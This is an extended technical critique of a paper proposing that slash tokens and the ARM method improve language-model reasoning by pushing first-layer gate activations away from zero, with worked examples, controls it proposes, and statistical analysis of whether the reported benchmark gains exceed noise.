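This calculation assumes that the distribution keeps its shape. Otherwise, a higher variance doesn't necessarily mean fewer values near zero. For example, the values −1 and 1 have a variance of 1, and neither is near zero. Eight zeros, one 3 and one −3 have a higher variance, 1.8, but 80% of the values are zero. If slashes added independent noise, this would not be a concern, because such noise flattens a peak at zero. If they instead add a constant or change the scale, the effect on the number of near-zero values depends on the channel.

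The expansion also applies only to activations whose inputs are near zero, but SiLU gives near-zero outputs for strongly negative inputs too. An output within 0.05 of zero comes from an input between about −0.11 and 0.10 or below about −4.5. At −6, SiLU's slope is −0.012, about one-fortieth as steep as at zero, so the same disturbance barely changes the output. SiLU's curvature is also negative rather than positive for inputs below about −2.4, so more variance there slightly lowers the mean output.

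How much this matters depends on how many first-layer gate inputs lie that far from zero. Wu and colleagues found that about 70% of gate inputs in LLaMA-2 are negative, but most of those could be only slightly negative. Shi and colleagues could reasonably reply that a narrow threshold selects only values near zero and a few extreme ones. They do not report how many near-zero outputs come from each group. A histogram of the gate's inputs, alongside their histogram of its outputs, would show this.

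### The measured activations

The histograms cover the first-layer gate activations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma3-4B, with and without the change. In all three models, Shi and colleagues found fewer activations near zero and more of large size. They summarise the shift with four measures:

- Relative sparsity is the share of activations below a threshold set before the change. It fell in all three models.
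- The L1 norm is the sum of the activations' absolute values. It rose.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives large activations more weight. It also rose.
- The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, is used here as a measure of how smooth the histogram is. Shi and colleagues report that smoothness improved.

The best evidence in this account is the finding that near-zero activations become rarer in three models from three families. If that finding is correct, the flaws in the derivation don't undermine it and only leave the reason unknown.

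The measures are less useful for showing what kind of change occurred, because most of them would move in the same direction if every activation grew by the same factor. The table below compares this uniform rescaling with a change to one small activation, using four made-up activations and a near-zero threshold of 0.05.

| | Before | All multiplied by 1.3 | Smallest moved to 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
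| Activations | 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.013, 0.052, 0.13, 0.65 | 0.08, 0.04, 0.10, 0.50 |
| Share below threshold | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| L1 norm | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| L2 norm | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Only the Gini coefficient separates the two cases, and only when it is computed from absolute values, as it is here. The usual formula divides by the mean, which can be close to zero because gate activations can be positive or negative. A small rise in the mean can then change the coefficient a lot without much change in the histogram's shape. The paper refers to "smaller absolute values" of the coefficient, which suggests that it was sometimes negative and that the calculation used signed activations. If so, the Gini result doesn't rule out a simple shift or rescaling either.

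It is also unclear whether the change came from real slashes in the prompt or from applying the transformation λ × output + bias directly to the attention output. The text describes the comparison as before and after this transformation, which could mean either. Applying the formula alone would show how the proposed mechanism affects activations, but not that slashes have the same effect.

### The missing link to accuracy

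Even if slashes reduce the number of near-zero activations, that doesn't show that the reduction raises accuracy. Of the three models with histograms, Gemma3-4B does not appear in the accuracy tests with slashes. Slashes barely changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MATH-500 score in the main experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 but hardly at all on AIME 2024.

The length experiment is a rough test of the link. More slashes take more attention, so by this account they should shift the activations more, but accuracy followed no steady trend before its sharp fall. Shi and colleagues suggest that too large a shift damages the model's representation of the text, which is plausible. Wang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for learned prefixes, which can outweigh the input when they are too long. But without a measurement of where the shift starts to do harm, the account can fit almost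 any pattern of results. The account also conflicts with the variance proof, which guarantees an increase in variance only when the loss of attention is large, whereas the benefits appeared with short runs of slashes.

The choice of symbol poses a similar problem, because question marks also dilute attention but lowered the MATH-500 scores of three models. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference between symbols to "differing degrees of transformation". If accuracy depends on the share of near-zero activations, symbols that improve accuracy should reduce that share by more, or at least by a more suitable amount, than symbols that harm accuracy. Measuring the share for every combination of model, symbol and length would show whether it predicts accuracy.

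A more direct test would copy activations from one run to another, as Brauer and colleagues did with filler tokens. Researchers could record the first-layer gate activations for the question's tokens in a run with slashes, then insert them into a run without slashes. If accuracy rose as much as it does with real slashes, the first-layer change would be enough to explain the effect. If it didn't, the slashes would probably be affecting the model in another way, such as through later layers, where the tokens of the written solution can still attend to them.

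A second version could shuffle the recorded changes among channels before inserting them. This would test whether it matters which activations change, while keeping the overall amount of change the same.

Shi and colleagues report no such experiments. They offer ARM as support because it moves activations away from zero without slashes and, they report, brings similar gains. They suspect that ARM helps by strengthening tokens such as digits and operators. But ARM and slashes could raise accuracy for unrelated reasons. ARM's gains would support this account of the slashes only if its edits resembled the changes that slashes cause.

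## The redistribution algorithm, step by step

ARM leaves the prompt alone and changes the first layer's gate activations directly.

### The procedure

1. Compute the gate activations as usual.
2. Find their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the activations from their own median. A few very large values hardly affect this measure of spread.
3. Set a threshold ε = κ × MAD × c. The constant κ is normally 1.4826, which makes κ × MAD equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The user chooses c.
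4. Find the share p of activations between −ε and ε. If p is below 0.02, raise it to 0.02, and if it is above 0.25, lower it to 0.25.
5. Select that share of the activations, starting with those closest to zero.
6. Add a random amount to each selected activation. If the activation is positive, the amount lies between 0 and the p₁-th percentile of all the activations. If it is negative, the amount lies between the lowest activation and 0.
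7. Multiply the result by the up-projection and apply the down-projection as usual.

Step 5 selects every activation within ε of zero unless one of the limits in step 4 applies. Step 6 keeps each activation's sign, so small positive values rise and small negative values fall.

"Near zero" is relative to the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten would also multiply the MAD, the threshold and the random amounts by ten, and ARM would select the same channels. The same rescaling would change relative sparsity, which Shi and colleagues measured for the slashes.

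### An example with ten activations

Suppose that a layer has only ten channels, with these gate activations:

−0.26, −0.20, −0.12, −0.06, −0.02, 0.01, 0.05, 0.30, 0.90, 2.40

The median is −0.005 and the MAD is 0.155. With c = 0.13, the threshold is

ε = 1.4826 × 0.155 × 0.13 ≈ 0.03.

Only −0.02 and 0.01 lie within it. That is a share of 0.2, which is inside the limits, so ARM selects both.

With p₁ = 90, the upper limit for the positive draw is the 90th percentile, 1.05, so the activation 0.01 can rise to 1.06 at most. The lowest activation is −0.26, so −0.02 can fall as far as −0.28. If all amounts in each range are equally likely, the two activations end up at 0.535 and −0.15 on average.

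These moves are large compared with the threshold. The activation 0.01 starts as the smallest of the ten in magnitude, but about 72% of the time it ends up above 0.30, which makes it the third-highest. The activation 0.05, just outside the threshold, does not change. ARM therefore changes the order of the channels as well as their sizes.

The moves are also uneven, averaging 0.525 upwards and 0.13 downwards, because SiLU has a minimum but no maximum. The lowest possible result, −0.28, is slightly below that minimum of about −0.278, so no gate input could produce it. This is unlikely to matter in itself, since the down-projection receives only the product of the gate activation and the up-projection value. An activation of −0.28 with an up-projection value of 1 has the same effect as −0.14 with a value of 2.

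The size of the edit depends strongly on the percentile p₁. In this example the upper limit is 2.33 with p₁ = 99.5, 1.05 with p₁ = 90 and 0.125 with p₁ = 70. In a real layer the limit could be even lower. If 70% of the activations are negative, as Wu and colleagues found in several layers of LLaMA-2, the 70th percentile is close to zero and ARM barely changes the positive activations.

### Settings for each model family

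Shi and colleagues list the settings they used on the six reasoning benchmarks, leaving out the cases where ARM brought no improvement.

| Family | How ARM sets the share to edit | p₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (four models) | from the threshold, with c between 0.05 and 0.30 | 90 to 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (one model) | from the threshold, with c between 0.30 and 0.45 | 80 to 90 |
| Gemma 3 (two models) | fixed at 0.25, or 0.5 on GPQA Diamond | 70 to 96.5 |

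The settings vary between benchmarks for the same model, which complicates any judgement of the gains.

If the activations followed a normal distribution, c = 0.05 would select 4% of them, c = 0.13 about 10% and c = 0.30 about 24%. Llama's highest setting, c = 0.45, would select 35%, but the limit would reduce this to 25%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that is 3,584 of the 14,336 channels for each token. Real gate activations aren't normal, so these shares are only a rough guide, but they suggest that ARM edits a small minority of channels in most Qwen runs and close to the 25% limit in Llama.

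In the Gemma models, ARM edits a fixed share of activations instead of using the threshold because, according to the paper, an extremely high proportion of their activations are near zero. GELU does bring negative gate inputs closer to zero than SiLU does; an input of −4 gives about −0.0001 with GELU but −0.07 with SiLU. If more than half of a layer's activations are practically zero, the MAD is practically zero too, and a threshold based on it would miss most of the values it is meant to catch. A fixed share avoids this problem, but ARM then no longer adapts the share to the input, which was the purpose of the threshold. On GPQA Diamond, ARM edits half of the layer's gate activations, twice the usual limit.

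The paper advises setting p₁ above 80, on the grounds that this range covers the more common activation values while the rare extreme ones do little harm. Two of the Gemma settings, 70 and 75, are below 80.

Shi and colleagues also varied c and "the percentage p" together and measured the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. By p they probably mean p₁, since c already determines the share. The best results came from a small c with a large p or a large c with a small p, and accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with either setting. If p is p₁, the model benefited when ARM moved a few activations far or many activations a short way. That would make sense if the total disturbance has to stay within some range.

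The settings in the table partly fit this pattern, because Llama has a larger c and a lower p₁ than Qwen. Within the Qwen family, however, a larger c tends to come with a higher p₁. Three of the four Qwen settings with c = 0.05 have p₁ at 90 or 90.5, while every one with c at 0.15 or above has p₁ at 99.5. The trade-off may therefore be specific to the one model and benchmark in the sweep.

### When the random numbers change

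The paper's code includes no random seed and calls ARM from the layer's forward function, which runs once for the whole prompt and then once for each token the model generates. Unless the module stores its random numbers, it draws new ones on every call, so a 500-token solution involves about 500 separate draws for each channel that ARM keeps selecting.

Models normally store the attention keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. Each token's random edit therefore stays fixed once the model has processed that token, and later tokens attend to the edited version. If the digit "7" appears twice in a solution, each occurrence gets a different edit. Two runs on the same question can also produce different answers, even if the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

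If the module instead used the same random numbers in every call, the edit would be closer to a fixed change in the layer. Its gains could then depend on a lucky set of numbers, and repeating the run with the same numbers would not reveal this.

Several other details affect the results:

- The paper does not specify the distribution of the random amounts. Uniform draws are the simplest reading.
- It does not explain how ARM picks activations when a limit applies. Taking those closest to zero is the natural choice.
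- The MAD and the percentile could come from one token's activations or from all the activations in the forward pass. In the second case, ARM would treat a token in the prompt differently from the same token in the solution, because the prompt goes through in one pass and the solution goes through token by token. If the researchers ran several questions in a batch, each question's edit would also depend on the others.
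- The rule gives no direction for an activation of exactly zero. Rounding can produce exact zeros in Gemma when the gate input is strongly negative.

Anyone reproducing ARM should follow the code repository linked in the paper on these points, since a version written from the description alone could differ in all of them.

### Cost

ARM adds very little computation. The feed-forward layer multiplies each token's vector by three large matrices, while ARM does a few simple operations on each gate activation. Shi and colleagues estimate the ratio as

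1 / (2 × 4,096) ≈ 0.00012,

or about one part in ten thousand of the layer's work, for a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries.

This estimate counts one operation per activation and compares it with a single matrix multiplication. Finding medians and percentiles takes more than one operation per activation, but the layer also has three matrices to multiply by. At a generous 50 operations per activation, ARM would add 50 / (6 × 4,096), or 0.2%, to the work of one layer, and far less to the work of a 32-layer model. Actual running time could rise by more, because graphics processors handle many small operations less efficiently than a few large ones. The paper estimates the arithmetic but reports no timings.

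### The effect on the layer's output

ARM always raises a small positive gate activation, g_j, but the effect on the output also depends on the up-projection value, u_j. The sign of u_j determines whether the edit adds or subtracts d_j, which *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes as the vector that channel j writes into the residual stream. For the same channel, u_j can be positive for one token and negative for the next, and ARM may not select the channel for a third. The edit therefore has no fixed direction across tokens, unlike a steering vector, which is the same each time.

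For a single token, though, most of the edit is predictable. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and Q, its average is Q/2 and its mean square is Q²/3. The square of the average, Q²/4, is three-quarters of the mean square, so only a quarter comes from the randomness of the draw. The same is true for negative activations. A version of ARM that always added Q/2 would keep most of the edit and give the same answer every time. Comparing it with the original would help test whether random noise explains the gains.

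The selection step also can't distinguish a gate input near zero from a strongly negative one (a closed gate), since SiLU gives near-zero outputs for both. With a threshold of 0.03, it selects channels with gate inputs between about −0.06 and 0.06 as well as those below about −5.1. With GELU, which Gemma uses, the lower cutoff is about −2.2, so closed gates qualify more easily.

Suppose that ARM lowers an activation from −0.015 to −0.15. If the gate input was −0.03, this is equivalent to lowering the input to −0.37. If it was −6, this is equivalent to raising it to −2.9, which partly reopens a gate that the model had closed. Shi and colleagues want to strengthen information that the model activates too weakly. That could be the case when the gate input is near zero, but when the gate is closed, the activation may be small because the channel is irrelevant to the token.

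Small positive activations don't have this problem because they come only from gate inputs slightly above zero. For small negative activations, selecting channels by their gate input, which the model computes one step earlier, would separate the two groups. Running ARM on each group separately would show which one produces the gains.

The sign rule also exaggerates tiny differences. Gate inputs of 0.002 and −0.002 give activations of about 0.001 and −0.001, but in the ten-channel example, ARM would move the first to about 0.53 on average and the second to about −0.13. It amplifies this difference whether the sign carries information or is mostly an accident of rounding or context.

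### Uniform rescaling

Uniform rescaling is a simpler edit that also makes activations larger if its factor, α, is above 1. Because the down-projection is linear, it multiplies the layer's whole output m by α:

(αg₁)u₁d₁ + (αg₂)u₂d₂ + … = αm

If r is the residual stream after the first layer's attention and m is that layer's feed-forward output, the second layer receives r + αm instead of r + m. RMSNorm removes the overall scale of this input, so the edit affects the second layer's attention only by changing the mix of r and m.

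For example, let r = (4, 0) and m = (0, 3). Their sum is (4, 3), and RMSNorm without its learned weights maps it to about (1.13, 0.85). Multiplying m by α = 1.3 changes the sum to (4, 3.9), which RMSNorm maps to about (1.01, 0.99). This rotates the vector about 7 degrees towards m.

For α close to 1, the angle of the turn in radians is approximately

(α − 1) × |m⊥| / |r + m|,

where m⊥ is the part of m perpendicular to r + m. Rescaling therefore matters most in layers whose output is large compared with the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured these sizes in Llama 3.1 70B and found that the stream grows with depth faster than the outputs that layers add to it, so later layers have more difficulty changing its direction. The same α would probably have a larger immediate effect in the first layer than in a late one.

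ARM changes the direction of m itself. If every up-projection value for the ten earlier activations is 1 or −1, and the directions d_j are perpendicular and have length 1, ARM's average edit adds a vector about 21% as long as the original output. Multiplying all the activations by 1.21 adds a vector of the same length.

| | Original | After ARM's average edit | All multiplied by 1.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
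| Activations within 0.03 of zero | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| L1 norm | 4.32 | 4.98 | 5.23 |
| L2 norm | 2.61 | 2.66 | 3.15 |
| Turn in the direction of m | none | about 12° | none |

Rescaling adds to the layer's output along its existing direction, whereas ARM's change is nearly perpendicular to that output because ARM edits the channels that were contributing least. In a real layer, the change would be less close to perpendicular, since 14,336 directions can't all be perpendicular to each other in a space of 4,096 dimensions and the up-projection values differ in size.

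Shi and colleagues compare ARM with the unedited model, with meaningless tokens and with choosing the best of several sampled answers, but they report no test of uniform rescaling. That test would be easy to run and would directly address their explanation. If rescaling by some α raised the benchmark scores as much as ARM does, moving activations away from zero would not be necessary for the gains, and changing the balance between the feed-forward output and the residual stream would be enough. A fair comparison would need to try as many values of α as the researchers tried settings for ARM.

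### Existing evidence on rescaling

No published study seems to have rescaled the first layer's feed-forward output and measured the effect on reasoning. The closest is Busigin and Pinter's test on the second layer of Llama-2-7B, where keeping the output at its trained strength worked best for assembling words. This suggests that uniform rescaling would impair at least some of what the early layers do, although a small loss there might not lower accuracy on mathematics problems.

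Evidence from training also suggests that the scale of feed-forward layers matters. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) varied the scale of these layers' weights relative to the rest of the model during training, and performance got worse. Adding learnable multipliers restored performance, because they compensated for the change and kept the layers' outputs at a constant size. A trained model may therefore already have a near-optimal balance between these layers and the rest of the model, at least on average over its training data, but that balance could still be wrong for a particular benchmark.

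In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) do report a gain from rescaling. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on mathematics, then multiplied one layer's attention and feed-forward outputs by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding them to the residual stream. As the factor fell from 1 to 0, accuracy on what they label as MMLU rose from 36.7% to 38.9%, with one small dip. They argue that on unfamiliar inputs the layer pushes the model's internal vectors too far from the pattern learned in training, so weakening the layer helps.

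The evidence for this gain is weak. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same baseline score for MMLU's 270 high-school mathematics questions. If the rescaling experiment used those questions, which would fit all its scores, the rise from 36.7% to 38.9% was six more correct answers. Sharma and colleagues also picked the layer from a group whose removal improved accuracy on the same task, so we should expect some gain. The layers they list for removal range from 10 to 25, well past the start of the model. The benefit also came from making a layer's contribution smaller, whereas ARM generally makes gate activations larger.

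Uniform rescaling would test whether the pattern of the edit matters. A second control would apply the random pushes to randomly chosen channels, to test whether it matters that the activations start near zero. The ARM paper reports no such comparison, but Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on a different edit, which zeroes the vector entries that have the largest RMSNorm weights before attention. Zeroing randomly chosen entries instead substantially reduced performance, as did zeroing the entries with the largest activations, so the selection rule clearly mattered for that method.

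## How large and how certain the gains on reasoning benchmarks are

The main test of ARM pairs seven models with six reasoning benchmarks, giving 42 possible combinations. Shi and colleagues left out three in which the model scored below 5%. Of the other 39 scores, 36 rose and three stayed the same.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
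| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.3 → 28.8 | 63.8 → 67.0 | 14.4 → 18.9 | 6.7 → 10.0 | – | 6.1 → 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.3 → 34.9 | 72.4 → 73.4 | 23.3 → 25.6 | 10.0 → 13.3 | – | 15.2 → 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.3 → 29.8 | 61.4 → 62.4 | 20.0 → 20.0 | 10.0 → 23.3 | 29.7 → 31.9 | 43.9 → 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 35.4 → 35.9 | 82.6 → 82.6 | 16.7 → 18.8 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 49.5 → 49.5 | 50.0 → 51.2 |
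| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.3 → 31.3 | 43.0 → 45.8 | 11.1 → 13.3 | – | 11.9 → 17.0 | 45.7 → 47.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 34.3 → 35.9 | 72.6 → 74.0 | 13.3 → 17.8 | 20.0 → 23.3 | 20.2 → 20.6 | 17.1 → 20.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | 33.3 → 33.8 | 85.4 → 86.2 | 25.6 → 31.1 | 26.7 → 30.0 | 31.9 → 34.2 | 9.1 → 11.6 |

Most of the MATH-500 gains are between 1 and 3 points. The largest gain in the table, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025, comes from solving four more problems out of 30. The same model gained nothing on AIME 2024, which has the same length and format.

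The scores on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and AIME 2025 all match whole numbers of correct answers in a single pass through the test, while those on AIME 2024 match whole numbers over three passes. If each model took the first four tests once, the models' combined gains were 51 correct answers out of 3,500 on MATH-500, 26 out of 1,386 on GPQA Diamond, 29 out of 1,148 on HumanEval and 10 out of 180 on AIME 2025.

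Guessing gives 25% on average on GPQA Diamond, and three of the models score only 27% or 28% without ARM. Two of them gained 1.5 points with it, or three questions, which is weak evidence of better reasoning when the models score so close to chance.

The paper says that smaller models benefit more. That is true of the Qwen models, where the 32B model gained 1.8 points on average and the three smaller ones gained between 2.7 and 3.6. But the two Gemma models both gained about 2.5 points, even though one is almost seven times the size of the other.

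### Base models, slashes and best-of-five sampling

ARM did much less for three general-purpose base models.

| Base model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.8 → 68.2 | 14.4 → 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 → 50.6 | 15.6 → 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.2 → 77.4 | 27.8 → 28.9 |

These gains amount to one or two MATH-500 problems and at most one answer in 90 on AIME 2024. Shi and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to weaker reasoning in base models. Their scores don't support this well, because without ARM the 32B base model gets 27.8% on AIME 2024, higher than its Instruct version's 16.7%. The two Qwen2.5-Math models, which gained more, are also base models.

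The paper compares ARM with adding slashes to the prompt for two models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slashes raised MATH-500 accuracy by 2.6 points and ARM raised it by 1.0, while on AIME 2024 slashes added 1.1 points and ARM added 2.3. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, slashes added 1.9 points on MATH-500 and ARM added 2.8, and both added 2.2 on AIME 2024. Shi and colleagues conclude that ARM is more stable, but one score per method can't show stability. The slash effect does look unstable, though, because Llama's gains here differ from those in both earlier slash experiments.

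The last comparison is with best-of-five sampling, in which the model writes five solutions and a selection rule submits one of them.

| Model and benchmark | Unedited | ARM | Best of five | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 14.4 | 18.9 | 14.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 72.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 25.6 |

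Shi and colleagues write that combining the two methods beats using either alone, but this happened in only one of the four rows. In the other three, the combined score is the same as ARM's. ARM does need much less computation than the other method, since it generates one solution instead of five.

Best-of-five was a weak baseline in this comparison and did not improve either model's AIME 2024 score. Its results depend on the rule for selecting one of the five answers, which the ARM paper does not specify. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists verifiers, reward models and language-model judges among the usual choices, and treats the rule as part of the method under test. The ARM paper also gives ARM's MATH-500 score for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as 67.8 in this comparison and 67.0 in the main table, without explaining the difference.

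### How large a gain has to be

A benchmark score is an estimate. The model may answer the same question differently on another run, and another set of questions might be harder or easier. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, that is √(0.638 × 0.362 / 500), or 2.1 points.

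A gain is the difference between two scores. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, and the gain has to exceed 1.96 times that to be significant at the usual 5% level. But ARM and the unedited model answer the same questions, and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. This shared difficulty cancels out in a paired comparison, which looks at the difference on each question:

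Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The more the two sets of results agree, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error. Wang (2025) studied more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. The table shows both rules applied to the average baseline on each benchmark, with all figures in points.

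| Benchmark | SE of one score | Gain needed, unpaired | Gain needed, paired | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.3 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| HumanEval | 3.5 | 9.6 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.6 | 18.3 | 13.0 | 5.6 | 13.3 |

Only the 13.3-point gain on AIME 2025 reaches the paired threshold. The gains on AIME 2024 fall short, even though averaging three runs makes that test more precise.

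These thresholds are for a typical pair of models. Whether a particular gain is significant depends on how many problems changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 16 more MATH-500 problems with ARM, but the ARM paper reports only the totals, not the changes in each direction. If 16 problems changed to right and none changed to wrong, the gain is almost certainly real. If 66 changed to right and 50 changed to wrong, the gain is 16/√116, or about 1.5 standard errors, which isn't significant. Wang's results suggest that about 115 changes would be normal for a model at this accuracy.

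The formula is unreliable for the AIME 2025 result because 30 questions are too few. The best case for ARM is that four answers changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so even the largest gain is not significant on this test.

Repeated runs of the unedited model are more informative, and they favour ARM. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025 ten times, averaging 7.3% with a standard deviation of 3.4. A score of 23.3% would be very unusual for that model. However, their setup was different, and the model scored much lower on AIME 2024 than it did in the ARM paper (12.3% against 20.0%), so its normal range in the ARM setup may be higher on both exams. The AIME 2025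 result is the one most worth rerunning.

Sampling more answers per question would resolve most of this uncertainty. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest difference detectable four times out of five is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. The example assumes that the two models differ considerably in which questions are hard for them. A model and a slightly edited copy of it should differ much less. If exactly the same questions were hard for both, Miller's formula implies that about 23 answers per problem, with and without ARM, would be enough to detect a real gain of 1.5 points on MATH-500. That is about 23,000 solutions, which takes little compute with a small model.

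Nearly all the individual gains are within the noise, but all 36 changes are upward. If ARM had no effect and the researchers had fixed every setting in advance, this would happen about once in 69 billion tries. So either ARM has some effect on these scores, or the researchers' choice of settings favoured upward changes.

### Choosing settings by their test scores

For both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ARM paper uses a different combination of c and p₁ on every benchmark for which it lists settings. It does not mention choosing these values on a separate set of problems. Its settings table has a dash where performance did not improve, so the researchers evidently saw the test scores before deciding which settings to list.

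Hariri and colleagues require researchers to fix tunable values on held-out data, not on test answers. Their requirement concerns rules for combining several solutions, but the reason applies equally to ARM. Keeping the best of several noisy scores inflates the gain, as it does with the slash lengths. If ARM does nothing and each score has a random error with standard deviation s, the best score still shows an average apparent gain of 0.56s with two settings, 1.03s with four and 1.54s with ten.

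Wang's model of question difficulty gives √(p(1 − p)/2n) as an estimate of s for one run. The next table shows how large the average gain would be under this estimate if ARM had no effect, accounting for the three runs on AIME 2024.

| Benchmark | Average reported gain | No effect, best of 2 settings | No effect, best of 4 | No effect, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
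| GPQA Diamond | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| HumanEval | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

Picking the best of four settings that have no real effect on accuracy would produce gains close to the reported ones on all five benchmarks. The paper does not give the number of settings tried for each cell, but four is not many for a method with two adjustable values. The estimate of s may be somewhat high. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, where the formula gives 1.5. If s is a quarter smaller on every benchmark, producing such gains would take about seven settings instead of four.

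If none of the four settings had any effect, the unedited model would still have the best of the five scores a fifth of the time, or in about eight of the 39 cells, but only three cells show no gain. ARM may have a small real effect, or the researchers may have tried more settings where the first few failed. Stopping at the first setting that beat the baseline would produce gains almost everywhere, averaging about 0.9s, even if no setting had any effect.

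None of this shows that ARM does nothing, because a real gain of a point or two would look much the same.

Shi and colleagues anticipate the charge of cherry-picking and give two answers. The first is that good settings formed regions in their sweep of the two values. This is reasonable, since pure noise would scatter the good scores at random. But the sweep covers one model on one benchmark, and a grid of single runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points will contain some clusters by chance. Repeating the grid with new random numbers would show whether the same regions score best again.

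Their second answer is that good settings stay within similar ranges for each model family. But Qwen's values of c cover a sixfold range, which leaves a lot of room to choose among settings.

The paper's own table provides a better argument. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B uses the same setting, c = 0.13 with p₁ = 99.5, on four benchmarks and gains on all of them (3.2 points on MATH-500, 4.5 on AIME 2024, 3.3 on AIME 2025 and 2.4 on HumanEval). If the researchers picked this setting using MATH-500 alone, selection did not inflate the other three gains. Those gains are small (four answers out of 90 on AIME 2024, one problem out of 30 on AIME 2025 and four tasks out of 164 on HumanEval), but all three are positive. The same setting is also used for three results from other Qwen models. Using it for every Qwen model and benchmark, without further adjustment, would be a fair test. Another option is to choose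 settings on the 4,500 MATH test problems that are not in MATH-500 and then run MATH-500 once.

### Baselines that disagree

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's unedited MATH-500 score varies between experiments by more than ARM's gain. It was 41.8% and 35.4% in the two slash experiments and 43.0% in the ARM experiment. The highest and lowest scores differ by 7.6 points, or 38 problems, while ARM added 14 problems. That gap is too large to be sampling noise, so something about the setup probably changed between experiments. The Qwen models' unedited scores are much more consistent. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for instance, scores 72.3%, 72.4% and 72.4%.

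Comparisons with other researchers' results show larger gaps. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated several of the same models with one standard procedure, averaging three runs on MATH-500 and ten on AIME 2024. The table shows their scores beside the ARM paper's, with standard deviations where they reported them. The last row comes from the slash experiment because the ARM tests did not include that model.

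| Model | MATH-500, ARM paper | MATH-500, re-evaluation | AIME 2024, ARM paper | AIME 2024, re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.8 | 51.7 ± 5.5 | 14.4 | 11.3 ± 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.4 | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 23.3 | 20.7 ± 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 | 20.0 | 12.3 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (base) | 67.8 | 3.3 ± 1.5 | 14.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 50.4 | 64.6 ± 1.0 | 15.6 | 3.3 ± 3.3 |
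| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.7 | 94.1 ± 0.3 | 3.2 | 52.3 ± 6.3 |

The 41-point gap for the DeepSeek model is probably due to a limit on output length. The model writes very long solutions, and Hochlehnert and colleagues, who allowed up to 32,768 tokens, found that lower limits cut solutions short and reduce accuracy. The 67.8% for the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model is harder to explain. It is 17 points higher than the 7B base model's score in the same table, and higher than the 57.5% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the 1.5B Instruct version. The paper also reports the same AIME 2024 score for this model as for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so perhaps the researchers mixed up the two. If they did, there is even less evidence on general-purpose base models.

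Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matters more for ARM. Its MATH-500 score before ARM was 15.7 points lower than in the re-evaluation, and ARM raised it by one point. When a model scores far below what it can do, some of its errors are probably about form, such as unfinished solutions or answers that the grading program can't read. An edit that changed the model's style could reduce these errors without improving its mathematics.

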